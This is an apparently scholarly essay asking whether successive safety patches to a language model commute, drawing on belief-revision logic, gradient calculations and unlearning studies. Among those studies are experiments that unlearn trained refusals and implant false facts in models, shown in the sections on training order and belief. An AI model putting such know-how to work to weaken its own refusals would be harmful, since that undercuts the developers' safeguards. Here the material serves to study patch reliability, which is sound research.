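Jin and Thielscher wanted something between the two rules. They use an example from Darwiche and Pearl in which an agent sees a strange animal, takes it for a bird, and then notices that it is red. An expert later finds that it isn't a bird. Under natural revision the agent also stops believing that the animal is red, though its color has nothing to do with whether it is a bird.

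Their remedy is a postulate of independence:

If ¬p ∉ Ψ ∗ q, then p ∈ (Ψ ∗ p) ∗ q

Independence has the same condition as C4 but a stronger conclusion. C4 only stops the agent from rejecting p, whereas independence makes the agent keep believing p. If a world where p is true and a world where p is false were ranked level, the first must now rank strictly ahead. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2006) uses essentially the same postulate, and calls rules that satisfy it and the other postulates admissible. Natural revision is not admissible.

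The postulate doesn't preserve the March patch, because the example doesn't meet the postulate's condition. An agent that learned only "refuse phishing" would still believe it should give out addresses. Booth and Meyer's own rule, restrained revision, keeps all strict preferences outside the front of the ranking and breaks ties in favor of the new correction. The example has no ties, so the rule gives the same results as natural revision.

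Now suppose "phishing only" and "both" are tied for third place. Under natural revision, the March patch leaves them tied, and after the June patch the agent has no view on whether to refuse address requests. Under a rule that satisfies independence, the March patch puts "both" ahead of "phishing only", and the agent refuses both after the June patch. Independence therefore protects a correction when the agent has no prior opinion about how the two corrections fit together, but not when it has one and that opinion is the fault the developer is trying to fix.

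A more direct approach would protect every belief unrelated to the new correction. AGM doesn't guarantee this, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its postulates allow an agent to respond to any contradiction by discarding all its earlier beliefs and keeping only the new one. Rohit Parikh proposed an axiom that confines each change to the relevant part of the belief set. The axiom is compatible with AGM, but *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* shows that it conflicts with the four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, so using both requires weakening one of them.

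### Several corrections in one step

Suppose the March patch had made the agent refuse to give out the addresses of both private people and public buildings. In September the developer notices that the agent won't give a library's address, and corrects it to answer questions about public buildings. If the agent took in the March patch as a single sentence, "refuse private addresses and refuse public ones", the correction contradicts that sentence. C2 then requires the agent to believe what it would have believed without the March patch, so it gives out private addresses again.

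Konieczny and Pino Pérez raised this problem with the example of an electric circuit. An agent learns that an adder and a multiplier both work, then learns that the adder doesn't, and C2 makes it forget that the multiplier works. Delgrande and Jin took the case to an extreme. Their agent starts with no opinions and learns a trillion facts as one long sentence. When it then learns that one of them is false, it loses all the others.

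They keep C2 for single sentences and change the input instead. In their parallel revision, the agent revises by a set of separate corrections, {p, q}, rather than by the single sentence "p and q". The agent's beliefs immediately afterwards are the same either way, but its rankings can differ. After revising by the set, if the agent later learns that q is false, it still believes p. So in September the agent would answer questions about libraries and still protect private addresses.

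Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, think that this guarantee is too strong. Suppose the agent is convinced that the circuit is wired so that the adder works if and only if the multiplier does. If it then learns that the multiplier is broken, it should conclude that the adder is broken too, but the guarantee requires it to believe that the adder still works. The objection seems right, because whether giving up one correction means giving up another depends on what the agent believes about them, and a postulate shouldn't settle that in advance.

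Chandler and Booth instead merge the rankings that the single corrections would produce, as they do for removals, and then revise the result by "p and q". For the March and June patches, this puts "both" first, "addresses only" and "phishing only" tied for second, and "neither" last. If the developer then decides that only one refusal may stay, the agent believes that it should refuse exactly one kind of request but has no view on which, so neither patch gains an advantage from its date.

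### Degrees of belief

Order matters less for an agent that has probabilities instead of a ranking, provided that it treats its evidence as certain. Ordinary conditioning replaces the probability of each hypothesis H with its probability given the evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Conditioning on E and then F gives the same result as conditioning on F and then E, namely P(H | E and F), as long as E and F can be true together. But once the agent conditions on E, it gives "not E" a probability of zero, and no later conditioning can raise it.

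The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence, which moves the probability of E to some new value x:

P_new(H) = x · P(H | E) + (1 − x) · P(H | ¬E)

Under this rule, the order of updates can change the result. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) illustrates this with contradictory evidence about one variable, where the last update replaces the one before. Updates on different but related questions can also interfere. Suppose an agent thinks that rain last night and a wet pavement this morning each have probability 0.5, and that there is a 0.8 chance that both happened or neither did. A neighbor's report sets the probability of rain to 0.9, and a glimpse through the window sets the probability of a wet pavement to 0.1. If the report comes first, the glimpse then lowers the probability of rain from 0.9 to 0.72. If the glimpse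 comes first, the report then raises the probability of a wet pavement from 0.1 to 0.28.

Marc Lange replied that this is no defect, because the two orders don't contain the same evidence. In the example, the report raises the odds of rain ninefold if it comes first. If it comes second, the probability of rain has already dropped to 0.26, so the report must raise the odds about 26-fold to bring it to 0.9, which makes it a much more persuasive report. Carl Wagner showed that if the agent represents each piece of evidence as a fixed factor that multiplies the odds, the updates give the same result in any order, because multiplication does. Hartry Field had proposed a rule of this kind in 1978.

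The commuting rule has a drawback, because applying the same factor of nine twice multiplies the odds by 81. Under Jeffrey's rule, setting a probability to 0.9 a second time changes nothing. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule suits correction, while a rule from Judea Pearl, which commutes, suits improvement. Training a patch until the model reaches a target refusal rate looks more like correction.

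The same distinction separates two ways of training on human preferences. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats direct preference optimization (DPO) and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) as rules that turn a model's probabilities for a fixed list of answers into new ones. DPO learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It multiplies each probability by a factor that depends only on those choices, so the order of its updates doesn't affect the result. NLHF seeks a model whose answers people would prefer to any rival model's. Its factor also depends on the model's probabilities, and the order of its updates can change the result.

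Holliday and colleagues then split real sets of human rankings into two groups and applied NLHF to one group and then the other, in both orders. At one setting, the order mattered in about 18 to 21 percent of the sets, and in half of those the results differed by at least 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their framework deliberately leaves out how training on one answer changes a model's other answers, so it doesn't show that the order of DPO patches doesn't matter in a real network.

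Spohn's ranking functions have a counterpart of Jeffrey's rule. To accept p with firmness n, the agent shifts all the worlds where p is true together until the lowest-ranked has rank 0, and all the worlds where p is false together until the lowest-ranked has rank n. According to *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013), the order of two such updates can matter if the propositions are dependent, meaning that the rank of q given p, κ(q | p), differs from the rank of q alone, κ(q).

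If the four worlds in the patch example have ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, then κ(q) = 2 and κ(q | p) = 3 − 1 = 2, so the patches are independent. When each patch is added with a firmness of 1, the agent ends up refusing both kinds of request, with identical ranks, whichever patch comes first. If "both" has rank 5 instead, κ(q | p) rises to 4, and the agent keeps only the last patch, as under natural revision. The order of the worlds is the same in both cases, but in the second the agent finds refusing both kinds of request harder to believe than the two refusals taken separately.

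### When a later patch should win

The Success postulate requires an agent to believe the latest correction, so it alone makes the order matter when two corrections contradict each other. An agent that revises by p and then by "not p" ends up believing "not p", and in the reverse order it ends up believing p. The only way to avoid this is to stop giving the latest correction automatic priority.

Belief merging treats its inputs as equals, so merging k with p gives the same result as merging p with k. One simple method gives each world a penalty point for every initial belief and every patch it violates, then picks the worlds with the fewest points. In the patch example, all four worlds get two points, so the agent has no view on what to refuse. If each patch counts double, "both" has the fewest points, with two, whatever the order of the patches. But if the inputs are a patch and its opposite,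 with equal weight, merging can't choose between them.

That result is wrong for a developer who has changed its mind. The September correction about public buildings was meant to relax the March patch. If the two commuted, the model would treat "refuse, then make an exception" the same as "make an exception, then refuse everything", and the developer could not relax a patch by issuing another. Full preservation would also be wrong here. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) mentions an operation called irrevocable revision, which keeps every earlier correction whatever comes later, so an agent that followed it could never accept an exception without contradicting itself.

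The case that corrections should commute is strongest when their order is accidental. Whether a developer discovers the address fault or the phishing fault first depends on which users happened to complain, and this is no reason to prefer one final model to another. Order does matter when a developer deliberately replaces one policy with another, because the developer intends the later policy to override the earlier one.

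Logicians who model legislation have run into the same issue, and Governatori and Rotolo added explicit times to their model of legal change, partly to handle retroactive laws. Katsuno and Mendelzon's approach to beliefs about a changing world also attaches a time to each sentence. With dates attached, "refuse requests for library addresses from March" and "answer them from September" no longer contradict each other if the March rule lapses when the September one begins. An agent with no earlier view on either can then learn them in any order and still follow the September rule once it takes effect.

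## Do the rules of belief change apply to a language model?

The proofs about removal and revision hold for anything that satisfies the postulates. Researchers who edit language models have often described their aims in similar terms. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) asked whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changes the beliefs that follow from it, and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites several other papers in which the goal is for a model to stay logically consistent when it takes in a new fact. But these are goals for editing, and a model may fall well short of them.

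### Training described as belief change

Aravanis goes further and describes training a neural network as a series of revisions and contractions. The result applies to feed-forward networks that take a list of zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. Each possible input counts as a possible world, and the network's belief set is whatever is true in all the worlds where it outputs 1. If the network outputs 1 to refuse a request, for example, its belief set is whatever is true of all the requests it refuses.

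A weight update that alters the outputs takes the network from one belief set, K₁, to another, K₂. Aravanis proves that a single lexicographic revision rule and a single moderate contraction rule can describe every step of training:

K₂ = (K₁ ∗ a) ÷ b

where a and b are sentences that differ from step to step. Both rules satisfy the postulates for repeated change.

The theorem assumes that, for any three stages of training taken in order, if the second and third disagree on an input, the first and third do too. The network's output for a given input can therefore change at most once. A network that leaks an address, stops after the March patch and leaks it again after the June patch has changed its output twice, so the assumption rules out the failure a developer is worried about. Aravanis acknowledges that nothing guarantees the assumption holds, but considers it common in practice and gives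 two small examples. One network learned to detect whether at least two of its three inputs were 1, and the other learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones in a set of 30 images.

The theorem also doesn't predict what training will do. The proof constructs a and b from the belief sets before and after the update, and it stipulates the ranking of worlds instead of deriving it from the weights. An earlier theorem by Aravanis drops the assumption and uses full-meet change, in which an agent discards all its old beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. Any step from one set of outputs to another fits that description, including a step that undoes a patch. Since order effects depend on the ranking, a developer can't use either theorem to determine whether the order of two patches will matter.

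### Does a model have beliefs to revise?

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with treating model editing as belief revision, several of which matter for order. One is that what a reasoner should conclude from new information depends on what it already believes. Suppose someone wants to know whether all ravens are black and learns that an object they hadn't checked is a green apple. This settles the question if they have checked every other object, but it is very weak evidence if billions remain. A researcher therefore has to know an edited model's background beliefs to judge whether its conclusion is reasonable. The March patch changes the beliefs the model has when it learns the June patch, so a difference between the two orders could be a defect or could be what an ideal reasoner would show.

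Edits also lack context. A typical edit is a prompt and the desired answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or evidence. It also lacks the date that logicians can attach to conflicting rules. If two edits give different answers to the same prompt, the data don't show whether the later one is a correction or an attack.

The theory of belief change assumes that each agent has one set of beliefs. A language model learns from text by many authors, and on one view it has no beliefs of its own and only simulates those of whichever author the context suggests. If so, an edit might change what the model says in one role but not in another. Hase and colleagues reply that training for truthful answers pushes a model toward a single view, though nobody knows how far. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found a model that still gave inconsistent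 answers after such training. They had fine-tuned it on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, and it used this false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Finally, it is unclear why a few gradient steps that make one answer more likely should lead a model to revise its other beliefs rationally. Models learn from fixed texts and fixed human ratings, neither of which requires them to practice updating their beliefs. As one sign to the contrary, Hase and colleagues mention that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from data that has proved reliable.

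### Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

To measure how far edits fall short, Hase and colleagues built an artificial dataset for which they could calculate the right answers. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, a public database, and made some facts depend on others. For example, where a person studied affected their likely occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model on the text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which gave the exact probability of each fact before and after an edit. They then tested the language model on 5,000 cases, making the edits with a small LoRA update.

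The edited model always gave the requested answer to the prompt in the edit, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed. But when the edit should also have changed a related fact about the same subject, the model gave the right new answer only 1 percent of the time. In one case, Hase and colleagues edited the model's answer about which university a woman had attended. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the inference. The model was tiny by current standards, and they acknowledged that a larger one might do better.

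Slocum and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 24 false facts. AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights directly, mostly failed to make the model use a new fact in related tasks. Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true often succeeded. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F could apply that belief when writing code for a smart oven. Models trained this way usually defended their false facts in a debate, but claims that contradicted basic science were less secure.

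Liu, Durrett and Choi (*PropMEND*, 2025) tried to supply the missing update mechanism. They trained a second network to alter the gradient of each edit so that the edited model could answer questions that depended on the new fact. On questions whose answers did not appear in the edit, their 1-billion-parameter model scored 22.4 percent, against 12.7 percent for the next-best editing method. On another dataset, it scored 64.0 percent when the test resembled the second network's training, but 17.7 percent on the hardest test, which used unfamiliar people, places and relations. A model can therefore acquire an update mechanism, but this one worked mainly on the kinds of facts it was trained on.

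Even if each edit reached all the right consequences, the result could depend on the order of the edits. The bakery agent draws every consequence of its beliefs, yet reversing its two removals leaves it with different beliefs.

### Revising beliefs inside a prompt

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests the postulates on language models more directly. It gave seven models 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which new information may contradict what came before. The models revised their conclusions using information in the prompt, with no change to their weights.

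All seven models usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency). They systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, which in this benchmark means that unrelated beliefs stay the same, not that earlier patches survive later ones. Under repeated revision, the models kept relying on retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, handled a single revision better than standard chat models but deteriorated faster over a series of revisions.

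Newer work also suggests that models give up conclusions they should keep. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose a candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the priority. The models were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7 percent of the time when it should have stayed the same because the chosen candidate also had the highest score. Letting the models reason briefly first raised the lower figure to 74.5 percent.

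The order of evidence in a prompt can matter too. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) rearranged fixed sets of biological evidence and measured how the models' probabilities changed. The most affected of the three models they had trained for this task favored earlier evidence by 1.01 decibans, a change of about 26 percent in the odds.

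None of these results carries over to patches. In a conversation, the original statement and its retraction both remain in the model's input, in order. After two weight patches, the model has only its current weights, with no separate record of what each patch changed.

### What the postulates would require of a patch

To test the postulates on weight patches, a developer first has to decide when a model counts as having a belief or behavior. The postulates treat belief as all or nothing, but a model might give out an address in 3 percent of its answers. The developer could choose a fixed set of prompts, sample several answers to each, and set a threshold for how often the belief or behavior must appear to count.

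Success requires the unwanted behavior or knowledge to be gone. The developer can test this with requests that weren't used to make the patch, including paraphrases, translations and indirect questions.

Success may not be the right goal for unlearning. Contraction removes a conclusion, whereas unlearning removes the influence of certain data, and the remaining data may still support the same conclusion. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an unlearned model with one trained only on the remaining data. If that second model would give a certain answer with probability ρ, and a patch limits the answer to a smaller probability α, the patch suppresses the answer by at least ρ − α too much. With ρ = 0.30 and α = 0.05, the excess is at least 25 percentage points. By the same standard, training a model to refuse is correct only if the model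 trained on the remaining data would also refuse. Apart from randomness in training, this standard doesn't depend on the order of the requests, because the same data remain in either order.

The preservation proof depends on the assumption of inclusion. For a removal, this means that the patched model has no knowledge or behavior that it lacked just before the patch. The developer can test this by recording the model's answers to a wide range of prompts before the patch and looking for anything new afterward. To check preservation alone, the prompts need only cover the targets of earlier patches. The developer should compare the results with those from just after each earlier patch, because small changes add up. If each new patch is allowed to raise the leak rate by one percentage point, ten patches can raise it by ten points without any of them failing the test.

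Nothing in ordinary training enforces Inclusion. The loss for the June patch measures only how well the model refuses phishing requests, so it doesn't penalize the model for leaking addresses again. The June patch also changes many of the same weights as the March patch, so it can move a weight back to where it was before March, and experiments have found erased knowledge returning. The penalty that many unlearning methods add doesn't prevent this, because it protects only what the model should keep. Mixing the March examples into the June training data, a technique called replay, penalizes new leaks but doesn't make them impossible.

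If the patch works like a revision, Inclusion may offer no protection even in theory. It permits any new belief that follows from the agent's old beliefs and the correction together. When the correction contradicts an old belief, every statement follows from the two, so Inclusion permits any result.

Vacuity requires a patch to change nothing if the model doesn't have the fault. Training usually violates this, because a model that reliably refuses phishing requests still gives a small probability to complying, and further training lowers it. To measure the effect, a developer could apply the same patch twice and compare the change from the second application with the variation between seeds. The developer could also enforce Vacuity by testing for the fault first and skipping the patch if the model doesn't have it. But whether a patch is skipped may then depend on the order of the patches,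 as it did in the bakery example.

Extensionality requires two patches with the same content to have the same effect, however they are worded. But training works on tokens, so two sets of refusals that mean the same thing generally produce different gradients. A developer can test for this by making the same patch from two paraphrased sets of examples and checking whether the resulting models differ more than models from two runs with different seeds. Hase and colleagues found a related failure in their edited models, which could accept a sentence without accepting the statement that the sentence is true. Their measure of this mismatch rose from 0.40 before editing to 0.52 afterwards. An order effect might appear with one wording and not with another, so an experiment that swaps the order of two patches should try several wordings of each.

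### Knowing something and saying it

Fine-tuning on refusals trains a model to refuse, but the model may still contain the information it withholds. In terms of belief change, the agent adds "refuse requests for home addresses" and still believes that Ana lives at 14 Mill Lane. The preservation proof covers removed beliefs, so it doesn't apply to this patch, even for an ideal agent.

Slocum and colleagues found a similar gap between behavior and knowledge when they used a prompt to persuade a model of a false claim. The model used the claim in its work, but often abandoned it when told to answer according to what it believed. They also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, and found that the model represented the false claim differently from true claims it had learned.

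If a model gives out Ana's address after the June patch, it may have regained knowledge that the March patch removed, or the address may have been in the model all along and the June patch weakened a refusal. To find out which, the developer has to test the model before applying the June patch, using a probe or an indirect question, such as which bus stop is closest to Ana's home. If the model can name the right stop, the March patch did not remove the address.

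## Why does order matter when patches are made by training?

The result of training depends on the weights it starts from. The March patch has already changed the weights by the time the June patch is trained, so the same phishing examples give a slightly different gradient than they would have without the March patch. When each patch is a single gradient step, a short calculation gives the size of the order effect.

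### One step each

Let w be the starting weights, A the loss for the March patch and B the loss for the June patch. Each patch takes one step of size η. At w, the two losses have gradients g_A and g_B and second-derivative matrices H_A and H_B. The entry in row i and column j of each matrix is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j increases, so H_B g_A is the rate at which B's gradient changes as the weights move in the direction g_A.

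1. The step on A takes the weights to w − ηg_A.
2. At that point the gradient of B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A.
3. The step on B therefore ends at approximately w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.
4. In the reverse order, the same reasoning gives w − ηg_B − ηg_A + η²H_A g_B.

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

(A then B) − (B then A) = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms of order η³ and smaller

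Suppose a model has a single weight x, starting at 0, and takes one gradient step on each of two losses, A = x²/2 and B = (x − 1)²/2, with a step size of 0.5. The gradients at 0 are 0 and −1, and both second derivatives are 1. If A comes first, its step changes nothing because x is already at A's minimum, and the step on B then moves x to 0.5. If B comes first, x moves to 0.5, and the step on A then moves it back to 0.25. The difference is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.5² × (1 × 0 − 1 × (−1)) = 0.25. The match is exact because the smaller terms are zero for quadratic losses.

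The formula also covers gradient ascent. It stays the same if both patches use ascent, and if only one does, the difference changes sign but not size.

For a model with 7 billion weights, each matrix would have 49 quintillion entries, too many to write out. But a developer can estimate H_B g_A by measuring B's gradient at w and again after a small step along g_A, then dividing the change in the gradient by the step size.

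### Undoing a patch is a bigger effect than reordering it

A small step on B changes the loss on A by about −η(g_A · g_B), where the dot product g_A · g_B multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds them up. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the loss on A rises and the June patch undoes some of the March patch. This rise is proportional to η, whereas the order effect is proportional to η². With small steps, two patches can therefore undo each other almost completely and still produce nearly the same model in either order.

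The single-weight model shows this if it starts at 0.5, halfway between the two minima, and uses a step size of 0.1. With A first, x goes to 0.45 and then to 0.505, while with B first it goes to 0.55 and then to 0.495. In both orders the second step slightly more than cancels the first, and the final weights differ by only 0.01.

### When the order makes no difference

The main term vanishes when H_B g_A = H_A g_B. The simplest case is when the two losses depend on separate weights. Changing A's weights then leaves B's gradient unchanged, and vice versa, so both orders give exactly the same result.

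Order can matter even when the patches train separate weights. If the March patch trains one layer and the June patch trains another, the June patch's loss still depends on how the March patch changed its layer.

Order can matter even when the two patches' gradients are perpendicular. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at 0, and the patches' losses are A = x and B = y + xy. Their gradients at the start are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so neither step affects the other's loss to first order. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on A followed by one on B ends at (−0.1, −0.09), while the reverse order ends at (−0.1, −0.1). The results differ because the step on A lowers x, which reduces B's gradient in y from 1 to 0.9.

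Linear regression gives a condition that is easier to interpret. The model predicts x · w for an input x, and each patch trains on one example using half the squared error. If r_A and r_B are the initial errors (prediction minus target), the order term becomes

η²(x_A · x_B)(r_A x_B − r_B x_A)

It is zero if the inputs don't overlap (x_A · x_B = 0). Side effects depend on the same overlap. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows that in linear regression, gradient ascent on one example affects another only through their overlap, and the leading part of the extra loss grows as the square of the overlap. A language model isn't linear in its weights, so overlap is only a guide to which patches are likely to interact.

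### From one step to a whole patch

A patch usually takes many steps, and the order effect at first grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The table again uses the single weight that starts at 0, with a step size of 0.01.

| Steps per patch | Final x, A first | Final x, B first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.0956 | 0.0865 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.232 | 0.402 |
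| 500 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.987 |

Ten times as many steps make the difference about 91 times as large. After 500 steps, each patch has moved x almost to that patch's own minimum, so the last patch determines the result. The difference is then nearly 10,000 times as large as after one step, and it stops growing because further steps barely move x.

In most language-model training, a developer can't predict the effect of a long patch from one measurement at the start, because gradients and second derivatives change as the weights move, and common optimizers such as AdamW scale each step using past gradients.

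With more weights, a single model may be able to satisfy both patches, but training on them one after the other may not produce that model. Suppose a linear model with two weights, both starting at 0, gives each request a refusal score and refuses if the score is above 0.5. A request for a home address has input (1, 0), and a request for a library's address has input (0.6, 0.8). The overlap between these inputs, measured by their dot product, is 0.6. One patch trains the home address score to 1, and the other trains the library score to 0.

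If the home-address patch comes first and each patch is trained to convergence, the weights go to (1, 0) and then to (0.64, −0.48). The model scores the home address at 0.64 and the library at 0, so it handles both correctly. If the library patch comes first, it changes nothing, because the library's score is already 0. The home-address patch then sets the weights to (1, 0), which gives the library a score of 0.6, and the model refuses to give the library's address. Weights of (1, −0.75) would satisfy both patches exactly, but neither order reaches them. Alternating between the two examples would bring the weights steadily closer, which is the idea behind replay.

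### Later training can shrink the difference

Suppose two orders have left the single weight at 0.5 and 0.25, and the developer then applies the same third patch to both models. A descent step of size 0.5 on A halves both weights, so the gap between them falls from 0.25 to 0.125. An ascent step of the same size multiplies both weights by 1.5, so the gap grows to 0.375. In general, if h is the second derivative of the loss and η is the step size, a descent step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh and an ascent step multiplies it by 1 + ηh.

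Wang and colleagues studied the shrinking case, starting every order of deletion requests from the same trained model. They proved that if every request shrinks differences by at least a factor ρ < 1, and the requests otherwise act on the weights in the same linear way, then the influence of everything before the last L requests falls in proportion to ρ^L. They also varied the step size in an experiment on classifiers and found a fitted slope of 1.97, close to the second-order slope of 2 that their analysis predicts, which would mean that doubling the step size quadruples the effect.

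Wang and colleagues then deleted groups of image classes from a full network with two standard unlearning methods. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retained data, and SalUn changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. They compared sequences that began differently but ended with the same two requests. The typical gap between the sequences' scores shrank to 6.9 percent of its earlier size under NegGrad+ and 10.2 percent under SalUn. With four requests, the score depended mainly on the last request under NegGrad+ and generally on the last two under SalUn.

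These scores are distances from a reference, so the models themselves may still have differed. But if the pattern holds for language models, a developer could focus on the order of the most recent patches. Later training that erases the effect of the early patches' order may also weaken or erase the patches themselves.

Finding the best order is harder. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether any order reaches a given score is NP-complete, even when each request is one small descent step on a bowl-shaped loss, so no known method solves every case quickly. Some cases are still easy. For three simple image classifiers with eight requests each, eight trial runs were enough to identify the best of 40,320 possible orders.

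### Ascent makes early steps matter more

Gradient ascent amplifies early differences, which helps explain why the order of samples within a single forget set matters. Kumar and colleagues use a second-order analysis to trace this effect to ascent steps not commuting. They propose starting with the samples whose labels the model predicts with the most certainty and ending with those it predicts with the least.

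They reason that this limits how far the weights drift early on. That fits how classifiers learn, because an example that a classifier labels confidently and correctly usually has a small gradient. Starting with such examples keeps the first steps small, so later steps have less drift to amplify.

They tested the rule on text classification and on image classification with convolutional networks and vision transformers. Compared with random order, it preserved more of the models' performance on retained data, and forgetting remained effective. It also made plain gradient ascent more competitive with several other methods that don't use retained data. The earlier version, *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning*, presented at a workshop in April 2026, used images from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Sorting the samples by loss or gradient size also affected the outcome there,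 so the effect doesn't depend on one measure of uncertainty.

A developer with several patches waiting could try the same approach and apply those with small gradients first, though Kumar and colleagues did not test this. The developer can always choose the order of examples within each patch.

### The same unlearning after different training

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study how gradient ascent affects two models trained on the same data in different orders. Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples. One model learns dataset A and then dataset B, and the other learns B and then A. Each stage finds the weights that best fit its data, with a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights. Both models then take t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set.

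The targets in the forget set push both models equally, so they cancel when one model's weights are subtracted from the other's. What remains is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ_0, with M = (2η/k)XᵀX

Here Δ_0 is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, Δ_t is the difference after t steps, X holds the inputs of the k forget examples, one per row, and I is the identity matrix. The part of the difference that is perpendicular to every forget example's input stays the same, and the rest grows at every step. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on test data is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t), where ρ is positive.

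The theorem assumes that the data come from continuous distributions, that no input in the forget set is a combination of the others, and that the test set has at least as many examples as the forget set. Under these assumptions, the two training orders give identical weights with probability zero. The weights would be identical regardless of the targets only if every input in A were perpendicular to every input in B. This extends the zero-overlap condition from single examples to whole datasets.

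Yu and colleagues conclude that at most one of the two models can achieve retrain equivalence, which means behaving like a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data. If both were within an average squared distance ε of the same retrained model, they would be within 4ε of each other, but their predictions eventually move further apart than that.

Even if each model had its own target, retrained in its own order of stages, enough ascent would still carry at least one model away from its target, because the distance between two fixed targets doesn't grow. A serious weakness of the argument is that the squared error has no upper limit, so long ascent generally ruins a single model too, whatever its history. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that long unlearning runs often make models collapse, so they tested whether histories matter within a few steps.

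### Refusals learned last are slowest to go

For these tests, they trained five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Each went through four stages of training:

| Stage | Data | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 4,000 instructions with responses | 10 |
| New facts | 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors | 4 |
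| Mathematics | 8,000 worked solutions to school problems | 2 |
| Refusals | 4,500 refusals of unsafe questions | 2 |

The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages always kept the same order. Yu and colleagues then made the models unlearn the refusals. This is the opposite of a safety patch, but their aim was to study training history, not to break safeguards.

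They used three methods that need only the forget set. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the unwanted answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does too, but pushes less hard as that probability falls below its level in the model before unlearning. SimNPO works similarly but without the comparison to that earlier model.

The next table gives the results for gradient ascent. Each number is the fall in the average log probability of the trained refusal and 20 rephrasings after one pass of unlearning, so a larger number means more forgetting. The unlearning step was smaller for the two largest models, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

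| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

In every column, the model forgot least when the refusals came last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the refusals even became more likely. Across all three methods, the effect appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Yu and colleagues mention one exception, but their scores contain two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models. The other three positions follow no consistent pattern.

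Most of these results come from a single run because training took a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the differences between positions held up. The agreement across models is also hard to attribute to chance. If position made no difference, the last position would be lowest in all five columns in only about one of every 1,024 experiments.

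The quadratic example suggests part of the explanation. Just after training, the weights are near a minimum of the refusal loss, where the gradient is small, so ascent starts slowly. Later training on other data moves the weights away from that minimum, so ascent starts from a steeper point. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that training schedules that lower the step size toward the end may fit the last dataset especially closely. This can't be the full explanation, because some of their Llama models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged.

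Training history also changed the side effects of unlearning. In the two largest models, the effect on school mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on when in training the model had learned the refusals. Models that forgot the refusals more slowly often lost less of their other abilities, but not always. With a high learning rate, the small Qwen model that had learned the refusals last forgot them most slowly and also lost the most of what it should have kept.

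In a smaller experiment on how far forgetting spreads, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 unsafe prompts, each with two differently worded harmful answers and one refusal, in all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the harmful wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned it first, the other harmful wording also became less likely, until both were less likely than the refusal. A developer who tested only the targeted wording would have judged the unlearning successful in all six models.

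### From training order to patch order

Yu and colleagues kept the patch fixed and varied what came before it. They applied only one patch, so their experiments don't measure commuting or preservation.

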